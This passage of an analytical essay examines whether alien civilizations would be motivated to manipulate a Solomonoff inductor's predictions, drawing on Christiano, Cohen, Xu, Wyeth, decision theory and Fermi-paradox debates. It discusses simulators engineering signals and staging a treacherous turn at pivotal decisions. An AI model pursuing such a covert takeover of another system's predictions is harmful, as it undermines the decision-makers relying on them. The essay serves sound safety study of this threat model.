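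A timid civilization that has filled a large universe with what it values may be so close to the upper limit of value that a second universe would add almost nothing. It would then not bother to influence one, as X4vier first suggested. It might still want to stop atrocities elsewhere, though. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical that badness has a limit, since additional years of a bad life do not seem to matter progressively less. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, states fanaticism for losses as well as gains, so that for every bad outcome some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse.

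Limits on value also have odd consequences. Wilkinson objects that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on remote events they cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt. With an upper limit on total value, how much a new life adds depends on how much good there already is. Simulators with such a limit would have to estimate how well things go in every other universe to judge the value of influencing ours, though they would be surveying other universes anyway.

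One way to limit total value without making simulators indifferent to distant universes is to give every moment of experience in every universe a weight, with smaller weights in universes that have longer descriptions and all the weights adding up to one. Matolcsi describes this as a common answer to the problems of infinite worlds. A civilization that fills its own universe with happiness then still has only that universe's share of the total. But if the simulators' universe takes 30 fewer bits to describe than ours, ours counts for about a billionth as much. With the invented one-in-a-million chance of success, they should spend no more than one part in 10^15 of their resources on us. In a universe the size of our observable one, that would still be the matter of roughly a hundred million suns.

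Simulators may not be sure which of these theories is right. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if an agent handles this uncertainty by maximizing expected utility across theories, any credence in recklessness makes the agent reckless. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* defends a less demanding position. It argues that completely rejecting fanaticism conflicts with three very plausible principles, including that any outcome could be better or worse, but that the positive case for even a weak fanaticism needs much more contentious premises. As a compromise, it suggests allowing incomplete preferences, so that an agent need not rank the long shot above or below the sure thing. Civilizations with such preferences could reasonably make the attempt or not.

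## How many civilizations would have to try

If reasonable civilizations could decide either way about an attempt so unlikely to succeed, the motive premise depends on how many would decide to try. Cohen thinks the behaviour Christiano describes is about as far as possible from something that agents with different goals would all end up doing. Christiano and Xu reply that very few civilizations need to do it.

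### Instrumental convergence and its critics

An instrumental goal is something an agent wants as a means to something else, and it is convergent if it helps with a very wide range of final goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, credits the idea mainly to Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012). Survival is the most obvious example, because an agent that wants to make paperclips has to survive to make them. Resources, information and power are also commonly suggested. The idea comes from work on the dangers of AI, but it applies to any agent with goals.

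Christiano makes the same kind of argument in claiming that control over decisions in other universes would be useful for almost any purpose. Xu uses the term "instrumental convergence", but for an earlier step, in which agents who arise in a simple universe expand until they control it.

Critics of instrumental convergence point out that people do not pursue everything that would be useful to them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates Bostrom's definition into two claims: that certain things would help agents with many different goals, and that many agents will therefore pursue them. The first does not establish the second, because agents usually have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others for one. Thorstad could use more money but would not rob a bank to get it, even with no chance of being caught. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*,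 gives a milder example. Being a billionaire would help Gallow do many things, but Gallow would rather keep the time it would take to become one.

Simulators could have similar reasons to hold back. Even if nearly all of them would find it useful to control a distant inductor, nearly all might choose not to try because they had better projects at home or disliked deceiving strangers.

Gallow then uses decision theory to find out how much convergence remains. Gallow imagines Sia, a perfectly rational agent whose desires are unknown to us. How much she wants each possible world is a random draw, independent of the others and with the same average. If she has only two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. With three or more, under slightly stronger assumptions, she is somewhat more likely to choose an option whose consequences are more certain. In Gallow's illustration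 with three options, her probabilities of choosing them are 38%, 33% and 29%. Sia also tends to preserve her current desires and to prefer options that leave her more choices later. Gallow finds no similar bias towards survival, resources or better technology.

Tarsney is more sympathetic, and concludes that power is a convergent goal in a precise sense. But it is often impossible to tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. This may be true of the choice between influencing an inductor and spending the same resources at home, since some goals need control of another universe and others need more computers in this one. Tarsney thinks convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. A civilization that rules its own universe might see a similar chance in a decision that would settle another universe's whole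 future, but most decisions offer much less.

These criticisms weaken the claim that most civilizations would try, but Christiano's argument doesn't need most of them to. Gallow also proves that if Sia has *n* options, she chooses any given one with a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1). If a civilization with random desires had ten possible uses for some spare resources, it would therefore choose to influence inductors with a probability of at least 1/512, a penalty of at most 9 bits. This bound is weak evidence about real civilizations, because it falls quickly as the number of options grows, and because an agent with random desires would accept any strange proposal half the time if its only alternative was to refuse. Still, it shows that a rare strategy can have a modest penalty even when nothing favours it.

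### Why one willing universe may be enough

Xu claims that one simple universe with willing inhabitants is enough. Xu adds that the universe only has to be simple compared with other programs that predict the data equally well.

Rarity still carries a penalty. Suppose that each extra bit of program length doubles the number of universes whose inhabitants could influence the prior, and that the inhabitants of one in a thousand of these universes would want to. Someone who checked these universes in order of program length would expect to go through about a thousand before finding one whose inhabitants were willing, and its program would be 9 or 10 bits longer than the shortest. It would therefore have about a thousandth of the weight of the simplest of them. This is the same 10-bit penalty that Christiano allows for a strategy followed by one civilization in a thousand. The penalty could be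 larger or smaller by chance, and there would be none if the inhabitants of the simplest of these universes happened to be willing.

Cohen agrees that 10 bits is small compared with the length of a description of a world like ours, but warns against treating it as negligible. The outcome depends on the difference in length between the simulators' description and their closest rival's, and that difference may be much smaller than either length.

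Cohen considers the closest rival to be the direct program, which chooses among the streams behind important decisions without any simulators who could attempt a treacherous turn. Cohen therefore asks which description of these streams is shorter, "data that matter to someone's important decision" or "what civilizations sometimes send". The second description needs bits to specify which "sometimes" is meant.

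### Cohen's estimates

Cohen put a number on each condition. Cohen was 50% confident that the best guess after an hour of thought and writing would fall within the ranges given.

| Condition | Best guess (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulators emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program has not yet printed anything | 18 | 10–30 |
| Simulators guess correctly how to control the output | 40, later 25 | 18–150, later 15–60 |
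| They decide to imitate the data behind important decisions | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide on a treacherous turn | 5 | 1–12 |
| **All five conditions** | **96, later 81** | |
| The direct program, for comparison | 30 | 18–100 |

Cohen did not know how many bits even the most trivial program takes, and left that unknown number out of both sides.

The fourth and fifth conditions, which concern motive, together take 20 bits, so only about one in a million civilizations able to manipulate an inductor would decide to do it. Christiano found this fraction surprisingly low but not totally indefensible, and thought it depended on how many resources the attempt would use. He also questioned counting the two decisions separately, because anyone who wanted to influence predictors would presumably make both. Cohen had separated them to allow for civilizations that control their output only to survive.

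If we remove both conditions and assume that every civilization able to try does so, the simulators need 76 bits. The direct program is still 46 bits ahead, which gives it about 70 trillion times their weight. With Cohen's later estimate of 25 bits for controlling the output, the simulators need 61 bits and the direct program leads by 31 bits, or about 2 billion to one. Even if every remaining number were at the low end of its range, the direct program would lead by 17 bits. On these estimates, the simulators lose because they take many more bits to specify than the direct program does, whether or not they want to try.

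Christiano also thinks the 20 bits make little difference, but his reason is that he believes the simulators are far ahead. He summarized Cohen's view as being that the gap was probably small enough for 10 to 30 bits of reluctance to matter. Cohen said this was about right, but then gave estimates under which those bits would make no difference.

### Searching for signals

Christiano mainly objects that the table requires simulators to meet the first three conditions separately. A program could instead search many universes for some pattern that a civilization trying to influence the prior could engineer, and print what it finds there. Christiano thinks such a pattern would almost certainly be easier to describe than "data that feed an important decision".

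Searching for signals would also remove most of the penalty for civilizations being reluctant to try. If the pattern rarely occurs unless somebody creates it deliberately, the program finds nothing in universes where nobody tried and continues searching. Its output comes only from civilizations that did try, however few they are. This is the closest the argument comes to requiring only that some civilization tries.

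Cohen accepted that the search would save many bits compared with the first three conditions, but thought Christiano had left out some of what the program must do. It must look for patterns that seem to have been engineered, not just patterns that could be engineered. It must also combine several signals or choose between them, and convert the physical signals into bits. A narrower category can also have a shorter description. "Prime numbers" is probably a shorter description than "numbers with fewer than six factors", although every prime is in the second group. "Data worth influencing" could likewise be shorter than "messages from civilizations". Cohen's very preliminary guess was that the two descriptions were within 8 to 15 bits of each other.

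Reluctance to manipulate inductors would still matter somewhat, because the program would also print conspicuous signals built for other reasons. A civilization might build one to impress its neighbours, mark a grave or keep its own simulation running. If only one signal in a thousand were an attempt to manipulate an inductor, the manipulators would lose about 10 bits, although the penalty would be smaller if they copied real data much more often than other senders did.

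### When reluctance would decide the matter

Reluctance changes the outcome only if able simulators lead their closest rival by fewer bits than reluctance takes away. With Cohen's figure of 20 bits, their lead would have to be between 0 and 20 bits. Cohen's estimates put them 31 or 46 bits behind, while Christiano thinks they are much more than 20 bits ahead.

Changing one estimate would be enough to make the outcome depend on how many simulators tried. Suppose the direct program took 70 bits, which is within Cohen's range, instead of 30. Simulators who needed 61 bits would be 9 bits ahead and control 99.8% of the prediction. If only one in a million of them tried, they would be 11 bits behind and control about 0.05%.

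Cohen's guess about the two searches could also put them in that range. With a search for signals 8 bits shorter than the search for important data, the simulators would lose their lead if fewer than one signal in 256 came from manipulators. If it were 15 bits shorter, the threshold would be about one in 33,000. The dispute about motive therefore matters most to people who think the simulators and the direct program are nearly equal.

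### Scattered reluctance and a shared reason

The obstacles considered so far, such as lack of interest, impatience and scruples, each stop some civilizations but leave others willing to try. An obstacle that stops 90% of civilizations reduces their lead by only about 3.3 bits, so it would take about 12 independent obstacles of that size to cancel a lead of 40 bits.

A reason to abstain that every competent reasoner accepts would have a much larger effect. The civilizations able to run the simulations are assumed to be extremely competent, since they have worked out their own physics and studied other civilizations. If the plan contained a mistake, they would be the most likely to notice it. The share who tried could then fall to almost nothing, eliminating even a very large lead.

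If half of all civilizations, for unrelated reasons, are unwilling to manipulate the prior, the simulators lose one bit, which hardly matters if they are 40 bits ahead. But if we think there is a 50% chance that some argument persuades every civilization to abstain, then there is a 50% chance that nobody manipulates the prior. Treating this uncertainty as a one-bit penalty would hide that possibility.

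But such an argument must persuade almost everyone. If it convinced 999 civilizations in every 1,000, it would reduce the lead by only 10 bits, just as scattered reluctance would. To cancel a lead of 40 bits, it would have to leave fewer than one civilization in a trillion unconvinced. A mathematical proof might persuade that many competent reasoners, but it is less clear that a philosophical argument could.

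### Decision theory as a reason to abstain

Decision theory is the main candidate for a shared reason, and Gallow describes a version of Newcomb's problem that shows why. Yesterday, someone analysed Sia's program and predicted without error whether she would hand over one paperclip today. If the prediction was that she would, she has already received 100 paperclips. She does not know what the prediction was. Under causal decision theory, she should keep the paperclip, because handing it over cannot change what happened yesterday. Evidential decision theory recommends the choice she would be gladdest to learn she had made, which is to hand it over. People who hand over the paperclip gain 99 overall, and people who keep it gain none.

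Simulators are in Sia's position if the target reasons about them without running them. Their message is like the paperclip, and the target's expectation that they will send it is like the prediction. Nothing they do can cause the target to expect something else, so if they reason causally, they have no motive to send anything, however much they value the target's universe.

Christiano says that neither he nor Cohen addressed this question, and he expects it to be the main point of disagreement for many people. If only a small fraction of agents act on this kind of connection, the simulators keep only that fraction of their weight, and if none do, the argument fails.

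Causal reasoners can still be targets, because one that thinks it is probably in a simulation has a causal reason to please whoever runs the simulation. But simulators who reasoned causally would have no reason to run it, because rewarding a copy doesn't affect the original. So if every advanced civilization adopted causal decision theory, there could be many vulnerable targets and nobody trying to manipulate them.

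Rejecting causal decision theory would not necessarily make simulators try either. Functional decision theory, for example, could lead them all to abstain if, as nostalgebraist suggested, beings who rely on the prior would all lose from tampering with it. They would be more likely to try if they expected to gain at the expense of targets whose reasoning was unlike their own. If advanced civilizations agreed about decision theory, the share that tried could therefore be close to 0 or close to 1.

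### Commitments that a target can check

In Christiano's intermediate case, a target simulates a civilization's early history to check whether its people commit to influencing the prior. Causal reasoners would have a motive to commit, because people in that early period cannot tell whether they are in the original history or the simulation.

Suppose a civilization thinks there is a one in ten million chance that its commitment takes place inside a check and wins it control of a universe as valuable as its own. If keeping the commitment would take a billionth of its resources, the expected gain is 100 times what it would give up. The civilization needs no unusual decision theory to find that attractive, but it must care about what happens in the target's universe, since the target will probably stop simulating it when the check is over.

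The commitment also has to last. A civilization that had outlived any plausible check would have no causal reason to send the message, and a target could foresee that it would change its mind. The founders would need to bind their successors, perhaps by building machines that would carry out the plan regardless. Only civilizations that could do this and did it early would count towards the share that try.

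A target that runs such simulations to find out whether it is in danger gives the people inside them a reason to endanger it. If targets were known never to run them, causal reasoners would have nothing to gain by committing themselves. A target with little computing power may have to reason in general terms instead, which leaves causal reasoners without a motive.

### What the target's decision theory does to the motive

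In the comments on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Christiano argues that there is little hope of ruling out the simulators' hypotheses without changing how the target makes decisions. A target that tries only to predict its own experiences will give simulators the benefit of the anthropic update. Christiano suggests a target that instead judges actions by their expected effect on what it values, and uses induction only to learn how its choices are connected to those things. The simulators might still dominate its predictions of its own experiences, but not its beliefs about the things it considers morally valuable.

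Kosoy asked whether Christiano meant a decision theory that blocked acausal bargaining, because the simulators' attack has a similar structure. Christiano meant something broader, and thought any approach that evaluated policies by their consequences would be fine. But he warned that a target that tried to learn its values by predicting a human would be vulnerable again.

If such targets were common, simulators would have a good reason to abstain whatever their decision theory, because correct predictions would win them no influence. That reason would not apply to targets that trusted their predicted experiences, and simulators would need to find only a few of those.

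### Wyeth's objections

Several of Wyeth's reservations in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* concern how many universes could produce willing simulators. Besides a simple universe, an early start and plenty of computing power, simulators need to care very much about influencing other mathematical universes with which they have no causal contact. Wyeth thinks caring about this may be a philosophical mistake, but leaves the argument for another occasion.

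If it is a mistake, and nearly all advanced civilizations recognize it as one, that could be the kind of shared reason that removes the effect. If it is only an unusual taste, it adds bits like any other obstacle. "Very much" may also be too strong, because a civilization needs only a mild interest if it can try with a small probability or with a tiny part of its resources.

A commenter who argued with Wyeth at length thought these objections made manipulation uncertain but were not very reassuring. The commenter argued that the conditions about caring and coordination require only that some life in the simulators' universe follow something like updateless decision theory and have a better prior than the target's. An updateless agent chooses the policy it would have wanted to adopt before learning which situation it was in.

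Wyeth also argues that the simulators' advantage should shrink over time. They would intervene at pivotal moments, which Wyeth assumes have short descriptions. There are only so many short descriptions, so pivotal moments must become rarer as history goes on. A target that has watched many of them pass without interference should eventually conclude that it is not in a simulation of this kind. But descriptions lengthen slowly, and a moment a million steps into a history needs at most about 20 bits. Fear of interference could therefore affect a civilization for many years. If the simulators' lead is small, as Wyeth believes, and also shrinks, modest reluctance could cancel it. Overall, Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not manipulated in practice.

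### The simulation argument

Wei Dai, whose comment Wyeth quotes, gives a version of the argument that relies on many copies instead of short programs. In Dai's example, the target and the simulators live in universes with the same physics but different starting conditions, and the simulators build a trillion physical copies of the target's planet, with hidden machines that can interfere. Dai argues that pointing to one of the copies takes about as many bits as pointing to the real planet, so each copy has about the same weight as the original and together they greatly outweigh it.

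Dai says the argument requires building copies to be a convergent outcome, meaning that civilizations at the target's stage are fairly likely to go on to do it. But Dai thinks the number of copies would more than make up for the civilizations that never build any. If only one civilization in a million made a trillion copies, copies would still outnumber originals by a million to one. Wyeth denies that a trillion simulations necessarily have a trillion times the weight of one. For example, if a program has to identify each copy by a number, the numbers take up to 40 bits, and all the copies together may weigh little more than a single unnumbered copy.

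Dai's reasoning resembles Bostrom's simulation argument of 2003. Bostrom argued that at least one of three things must be true. Almost no civilizations at our stage survive to become technologically mature, or almost no mature civilizations run many simulations of people like their ancestors, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation. If a fraction *a* of civilizations reach maturity, a fraction *b* of those run such simulations, and each of these runs *N* of them on average, the simulated share of all such histories is

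abN / (abN + 1)

If *a* is one in 10, *b* is one in 100,000 and *N* is a billion, then *abN* is 1,000 and 99.9% of histories are simulated. Low interest is therefore not enough to make Bostrom's second possibility true. Nearly every mature civilization would have to abstain, and Bostrom noted that they would have to converge strongly, so that almost none contained wealthy individuals who wanted to run such simulations and were free to do so.

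If the simulators' lead is large, sceptics about their motive need a similar convergence on abstaining. Such convergence seems more likely here than in Bostrom's case. A historian who simulates the past out of curiosity gets what they want as soon as the simulation runs, whatever their decision theory. Simulators who want to change a decision in another universe gain nothing in their own, and unless the target can check their commitments, they must also believe that their choice is connected to the target's reasoning. One wealthy eccentric might be able to run an ancestor simulation, but trying to influence an inductor may require a whole civilization to cooperate for a very long time.

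Simulators who run the target's history out of curiosity, without interfering, could even protect the target from manipulation. The copies in their simulations see the ordinary laws of nature continue, so the weight of those copies supports predicting that the laws will hold. Dai's simulators, who do interfere, would then have to outnumber the curious ones as well as the originals. If there were a thousand undisturbed copies for every one with a planned intervention, the target would give the intervention a probability of only about 0.1%, however many simulations there were in total.

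## Whether the argument reads human ambition into alien minds

The simulators who tamper with copies of a planet and the historians who only watch the copies both resemble humans. Christiano's evidence about what civilizations might do comes from our own, so a critic can call the argument anthropomorphic. On this view, Christiano's aliens are an ambitious, long-lived, computer-minded version of humanity living under a different physics. The critic can grant that such aliens might exist and still doubt that looking at ourselves shows how common they are.

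Critics could say the argument projects three human traits onto alien civilizations. The first is the wish to expand, which Christiano and Xu both assume when they suppose that life in a simple universe will spread until it controls most of it. The second is concern for what happens in other universes. The third is an interest in computation, especially in the idea that a short program could generate a universe. A civilization could have either of the first two traits without the other. Simulators need the second and third. Expansion would give them more computers and easier access to output channels, but they might manage without it, since Christiano thinks that control of a few small regions would be enough.

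### What a sample of one supports

A single case can be strong evidence that a trait is not very rare, provided the case is chosen at random. Suppose we treat every share of civilizations with some trait, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. If we then examine one random civilization and find the trait, the probability that fewer than one civilization in a thousand has it drops from one in a thousand to one in a million. Suppose we instead start by treating every power of ten between 10^−30 and 1 as equally likely, which gives a 90% chance that the share is below one in a thousand. Finding the trait in one random civilization would lower that chance to about 0.1%.

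Humanity is not a random sample of civilizations, because only a civilization that has invented the universal prior can ask how many others are interested in it. Anyone who asks will find the interest at home, whether every civilization has it or only one in 10^30, so finding it there should not change their estimate. (Some theories of anthropic reasoning count our own existence as evidence that beings like us are common, but others reject this.) The wish to expand is less closely tied to asking the question, so the human example is better evidence of how common that wish is. Humanity also gives us a motive we can imagine for influencing an inductor, but nobody has yet seen any civilization try, because humanity has no means of doing so.

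This is why Christiano claims only that our civilization has at least some real chance of doing anything it has a plausible motive to do. An unlikely strategy puts simulators at a disadvantage of only a few bits, so the argument doesn't depend on what the typical alien is like.

The rule behind the bound cannot hold for every plausible motive at once. Ten thousand projects can each have a one in a thousand chance if they do not interfere with one another. If they all need the same thing, their chances cannot add up to more than 1, so they cannot all have a chance that high. Simple output channels may be in demand for reasons other than influencing Solomonoff inductors. For example, a civilization might turn the place where its universe began into a shrine or an observatory, or forbid anyone to touch it.

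The bound can still carry over to minds with other origins, but it becomes weaker. Suppose that one able civilization in a thousand resembles ours closely enough for the human evidence to apply, and that one in a thousand of those tries. Then at least one able civilization in a million tries, whatever the rest do, and the penalty is at most 20 bits. Christiano's argument requires that minds like ours not be too rare among able civilizations, and we cannot learn from the human case how rare they are.

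The answer also depends on where such minds live, because the universal prior gives the most weight to the simplest universes. Xu's example of a simple universe is the Game of Life, whose inhabitants would be patterns of cells. Suppose that minds like ours arise only in universes like ours, and that ours takes 30 more bits to describe than the simplest inhabited ones. If reluctance takes off another 10 bits, the human evidence would guarantee the simulators only a weight 40 bits below that of the simplest inhabited universes, enough to cancel a 40-bit lead.

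In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu calls evolution a relatively simple mathematical regularity that seems likely to appear in many universes. Inhabitants of the Game of Life might then, like us, be descended from things that competed to survive. That would make it reasonable to expect them to want resources, but it would be much weaker evidence that they think about simplicity priors.

Vinn (2026), in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?*, doubts that intelligence always leads to technology. A mind with perfect, unlimited memory, unlimited capacity to process information and perfect communion with other minds would not need it. Vinn thinks that minds close to this ideal could be more advanced in science and culture than any society that depends on technology. They might never develop a theory of rule-following machines, because they never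 needed one to do a calculation. But minds that built nothing would probably be unable to write to an output channel, so they would reduce the number of civilizations able to influence an inductor, not the share of those civilizations that try.

In Christiano's story, the simulators know about Turing machines only from studying other civilizations, so the story assumes less about alien computer science than the objection implies. It still requires them to think of their physics as something a program could generate, and to suspect that somebody elsewhere weights programs by length.

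### Whether influence elsewhere is a means or an end

In a passage about unimportant decisions, Xu wonders whether some simulators might simply want to predict well and therefore try to make our universe more predictable. Xu is fairly confident in arguments from instrumental convergence, but warns that speculating about simulators' preferences "seems likely to produce errors in reasoning".

How far this warning applies depends on whether influence over another universe is a means or an end. Xu presents it as a means, since simulators would gain access to more resources. But the simulators cannot bring those resources back to their own universe to feed a population or defend a border. The resources are useful only to someone who already wants things to go a certain way in the other universe.

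Christiano's example, in the exchange with Cohen, is a civilization that values something like human flourishing and wants more of it wherever it can occur. Many human moral philosophers would agree that location makes no difference. But a civilization that wanted its own descendants to prosper, or its own holy places to survive, would gain nothing from influencing a distant inductor. Control over other universes is useful for almost any purpose only if most purposes don't depend on location, which is a guess about preferences.

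### The older dispute about absent aliens

Astronomers have argued about alien ambition for half a century. The Fermi paradox is that our galaxy is old enough for somebody to have settled all of it, yet nobody seems to have come here. In 1975 Michael Hart imagined a civilization that sends expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, from which the colonists later send out their own. If they never paused between trips, a frontier moving at a tenth of the speed of light would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. Hart concluded that there is nobody else in the galaxy, because other intelligent beings would have colonized it "as we have explored and colonized the Earth".

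Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, object to that comparison. When human populations grow exponentially, the growth is often, and perhaps always, unsustainable. Other populations, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, do not grow exponentially, yet are unquestionably intelligent. The galaxy might therefore contain many civilizations that grow slowly, or that expanded and collapsed. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) repeats the objection and adds that neither the long run of human history nor the full range of human societies can be described as a series of colonial expansions.

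The astronomer Milan Ćirković has made a similar point. *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, which he wrote with Robert Bradbury, calls colonial expansion an exception in human history and proposes the city-state as a better model than the empire. In *Against the Empire* (2008), Ćirković argues that advanced civilizations are more likely to improve how they use what they have than to seek more territory.

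These corrections weaken Hart's argument more than Christiano's. Hart needed expansion to be the normal course for a civilization, whereas Christiano's lower bound needs only some civilizations to expand. If one in a hundred human societies had built an empire, and the same fraction of alien civilizations did, the penalty would be under 7 bits. A compact civilization might also have a great deal of computing power, though one devoted to efficiency might be reluctant to use it on strangers.

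Defenders of the Fermi paradox give the same reply, that an explanation from motive has to hold for every civilization because a single exception could fill the galaxy. David Brin made this point in 1983, and *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) applies it to Haqq-Misra and Baum's sustainability solution. That solution works only if every civilization is too unsustainable to ever launch one colony ship, or if the long-lived ones "inevitably and eternally" decline to. Early humans, for comparison, spread because the number of tribes grew, however well or badly each tribe managed its land. Ćirković's review *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) raises the same difficulty, even though it calls the cliché that life fills every available niche a non sequitur.

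*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates how much rare exceptions can matter. It models "loud" civilizations, which expand fast, last long and visibly change the regions they hold, and supposes that they develop from more common quiet ones. In this model, we should expect even one other quiet civilization in the whole history of our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilizations becomes loud.

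### Where the comparison breaks down

Brin's demand for universality is too strict for simulators. An expansive civilization multiplies until its neighbours cannot miss it, but a civilization that wants to influence the universal prior has only the weight its program gives it. Reluctance therefore protects an inductor if it is common enough to outweigh the simulators' lead.

The two disputes also differ in what anyone can check. Astronomers can check their claims against the sky. Slowly expanding loud civilizations would occupy large, noticeable regions of it. Since nobody sees any, Hanson and colleagues infer that loud aliens, if they exist, expand very fast. They estimate that such aliens already control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume and could reach us in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Haqq-Misra and Baum suggest a different explanation for the same observations, that fast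 growth does not last. Better telescopes might find evidence for one side, such as the edge of an altered region or the remains of a dead civilization.

No instrument could settle the dispute about inductors. Nobody has a Solomonoff inductor to observe, and one that simulators planned to mislead would give the same accurate predictions as an untouched one until the treacherous turn. The closest parallel to seeing no aliens in the sky is Wyeth's suggestion that a target should grow more confident as pivotal moments pass without interference.

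Anyone who thinks the galaxy is full of aliens has to explain why none have arrived, which is why Brin's demand has force. There is no comparable observation about the universal prior that a believer could cite, or that a sceptic who says aliens do not care about other universes would have to explain away.

### What selection would favour

Hanson and colleagues answer the charge of anthropomorphism without relying on human psychology. In Earth's history, species, cultures and organizations have tended to expand into unoccupied territory when they could. Where the territory had resources that helped them reproduce, selection favoured the behaviour that had taken them there. Hanson and colleagues add that individual motives are "mostly irrelevant" to such effects. Even if any one civilization has only a tiny chance of continuing to expand, the few that do could have a vastly disproportionate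 effect on the universe.

The reply fits Christiano's argument, which requires that someone control a simple universe at late times. Most civilizations may be content to stay at home, but those civilizations will not control that universe's computers and output channels.

However, Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, suggests that selection on a cosmic scale may tend to extinguish species that advertise themselves, and that intelligent species might reasonably choose discretion. Several of Christiano's proposed channels, such as clumps of matter the size of stars, would be very poor choices for a civilization trying to hide. The danger would matter less to a civilization that had already outlasted its rivals, though, and simulators can wait until then to act.

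Selection for local resources would not make concern for other universes more common, because it rewards what helps a lineage spread in its own universe, and success in another universe does not help it do that. But selection would also do little to remove such concern. In the model of Hanson and colleagues, a loud civilization ends up with at most about 30 million galaxies, and an average galaxy has about 100 million stars, so growing from one star to that size takes about 51 doublings. If a lineage spends a billionth of its resources on distant inductors and grows a billionth more slowly as a result, it ends up smaller than its rivals by less than one part in ten million.

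So the concern would be about as common among the late owners of a universe as it was among the founders, though it could change greatly for reasons other than selection. Hanson and colleagues expect great distances to make coordination difficult, so one universe might contain many colonies that decide for themselves. If a thousand colonies each had one chance in a thousand of trying, the chance that at least one tried would be 63%. This would help simulators only with channels that a single colony could reach. One colony could be enough to influence a program that reads the highest-energy event in the universe, because that event could happen anywhere, but influencing a program that reads one particular cell would depend on whoever owned that cell.

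Selection gives more support to an interest in computation. Civilizations that calculate well should build better ships and defences than their rivals, so those that eventually control a universe would probably understand computers. They could then easily come to ask which program would generate their own physics. Concern for other universes has the least support from either selection or the human example. Selection could spread it only if successful simulators placed something like themselves in the universe of the inductor they influenced, and these successors then tried to influence other universes in turn.

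### When the target does the guessing

Unlike a true Solomonoff inductor, the targets that Kosoy and Matolcsi describe have to guess what aliens are like. If such a target has only one civilization to generalize from, as we do, it may itself anthropomorphize aliens, and this can do harm even if the aliens have no ambitions.

*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* compares the argument to a case for God. A thinker notices how unlikely it was to be a conscious being and not a rock, and reasons that another conscious being may have made the universe and may take a personal interest in creatures like itself. If so, the thinker concludes, it would be wise to find out what that being wants and do it, before it overturns the natural order as a punishment. Wyeth at first thought that this reasoning was wrong and that Solomonoff induction would not accept it. Wyeth now thinks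 that the inductor would give it more weight than people might, because it would not expect its data to come from a robot.

A mistaken view of aliens could determine what such a target believes. Suppose that simulators would lead by 25 bits if every able civilization tried to influence the target, but that only one in a billion does. Simulators would then be about 5 bits behind, and a well-informed target would give them 3% of the weight in its prediction. A target that assumed humans were typical, and estimated that one in a thousand civilizations try, would give them 99.997%.
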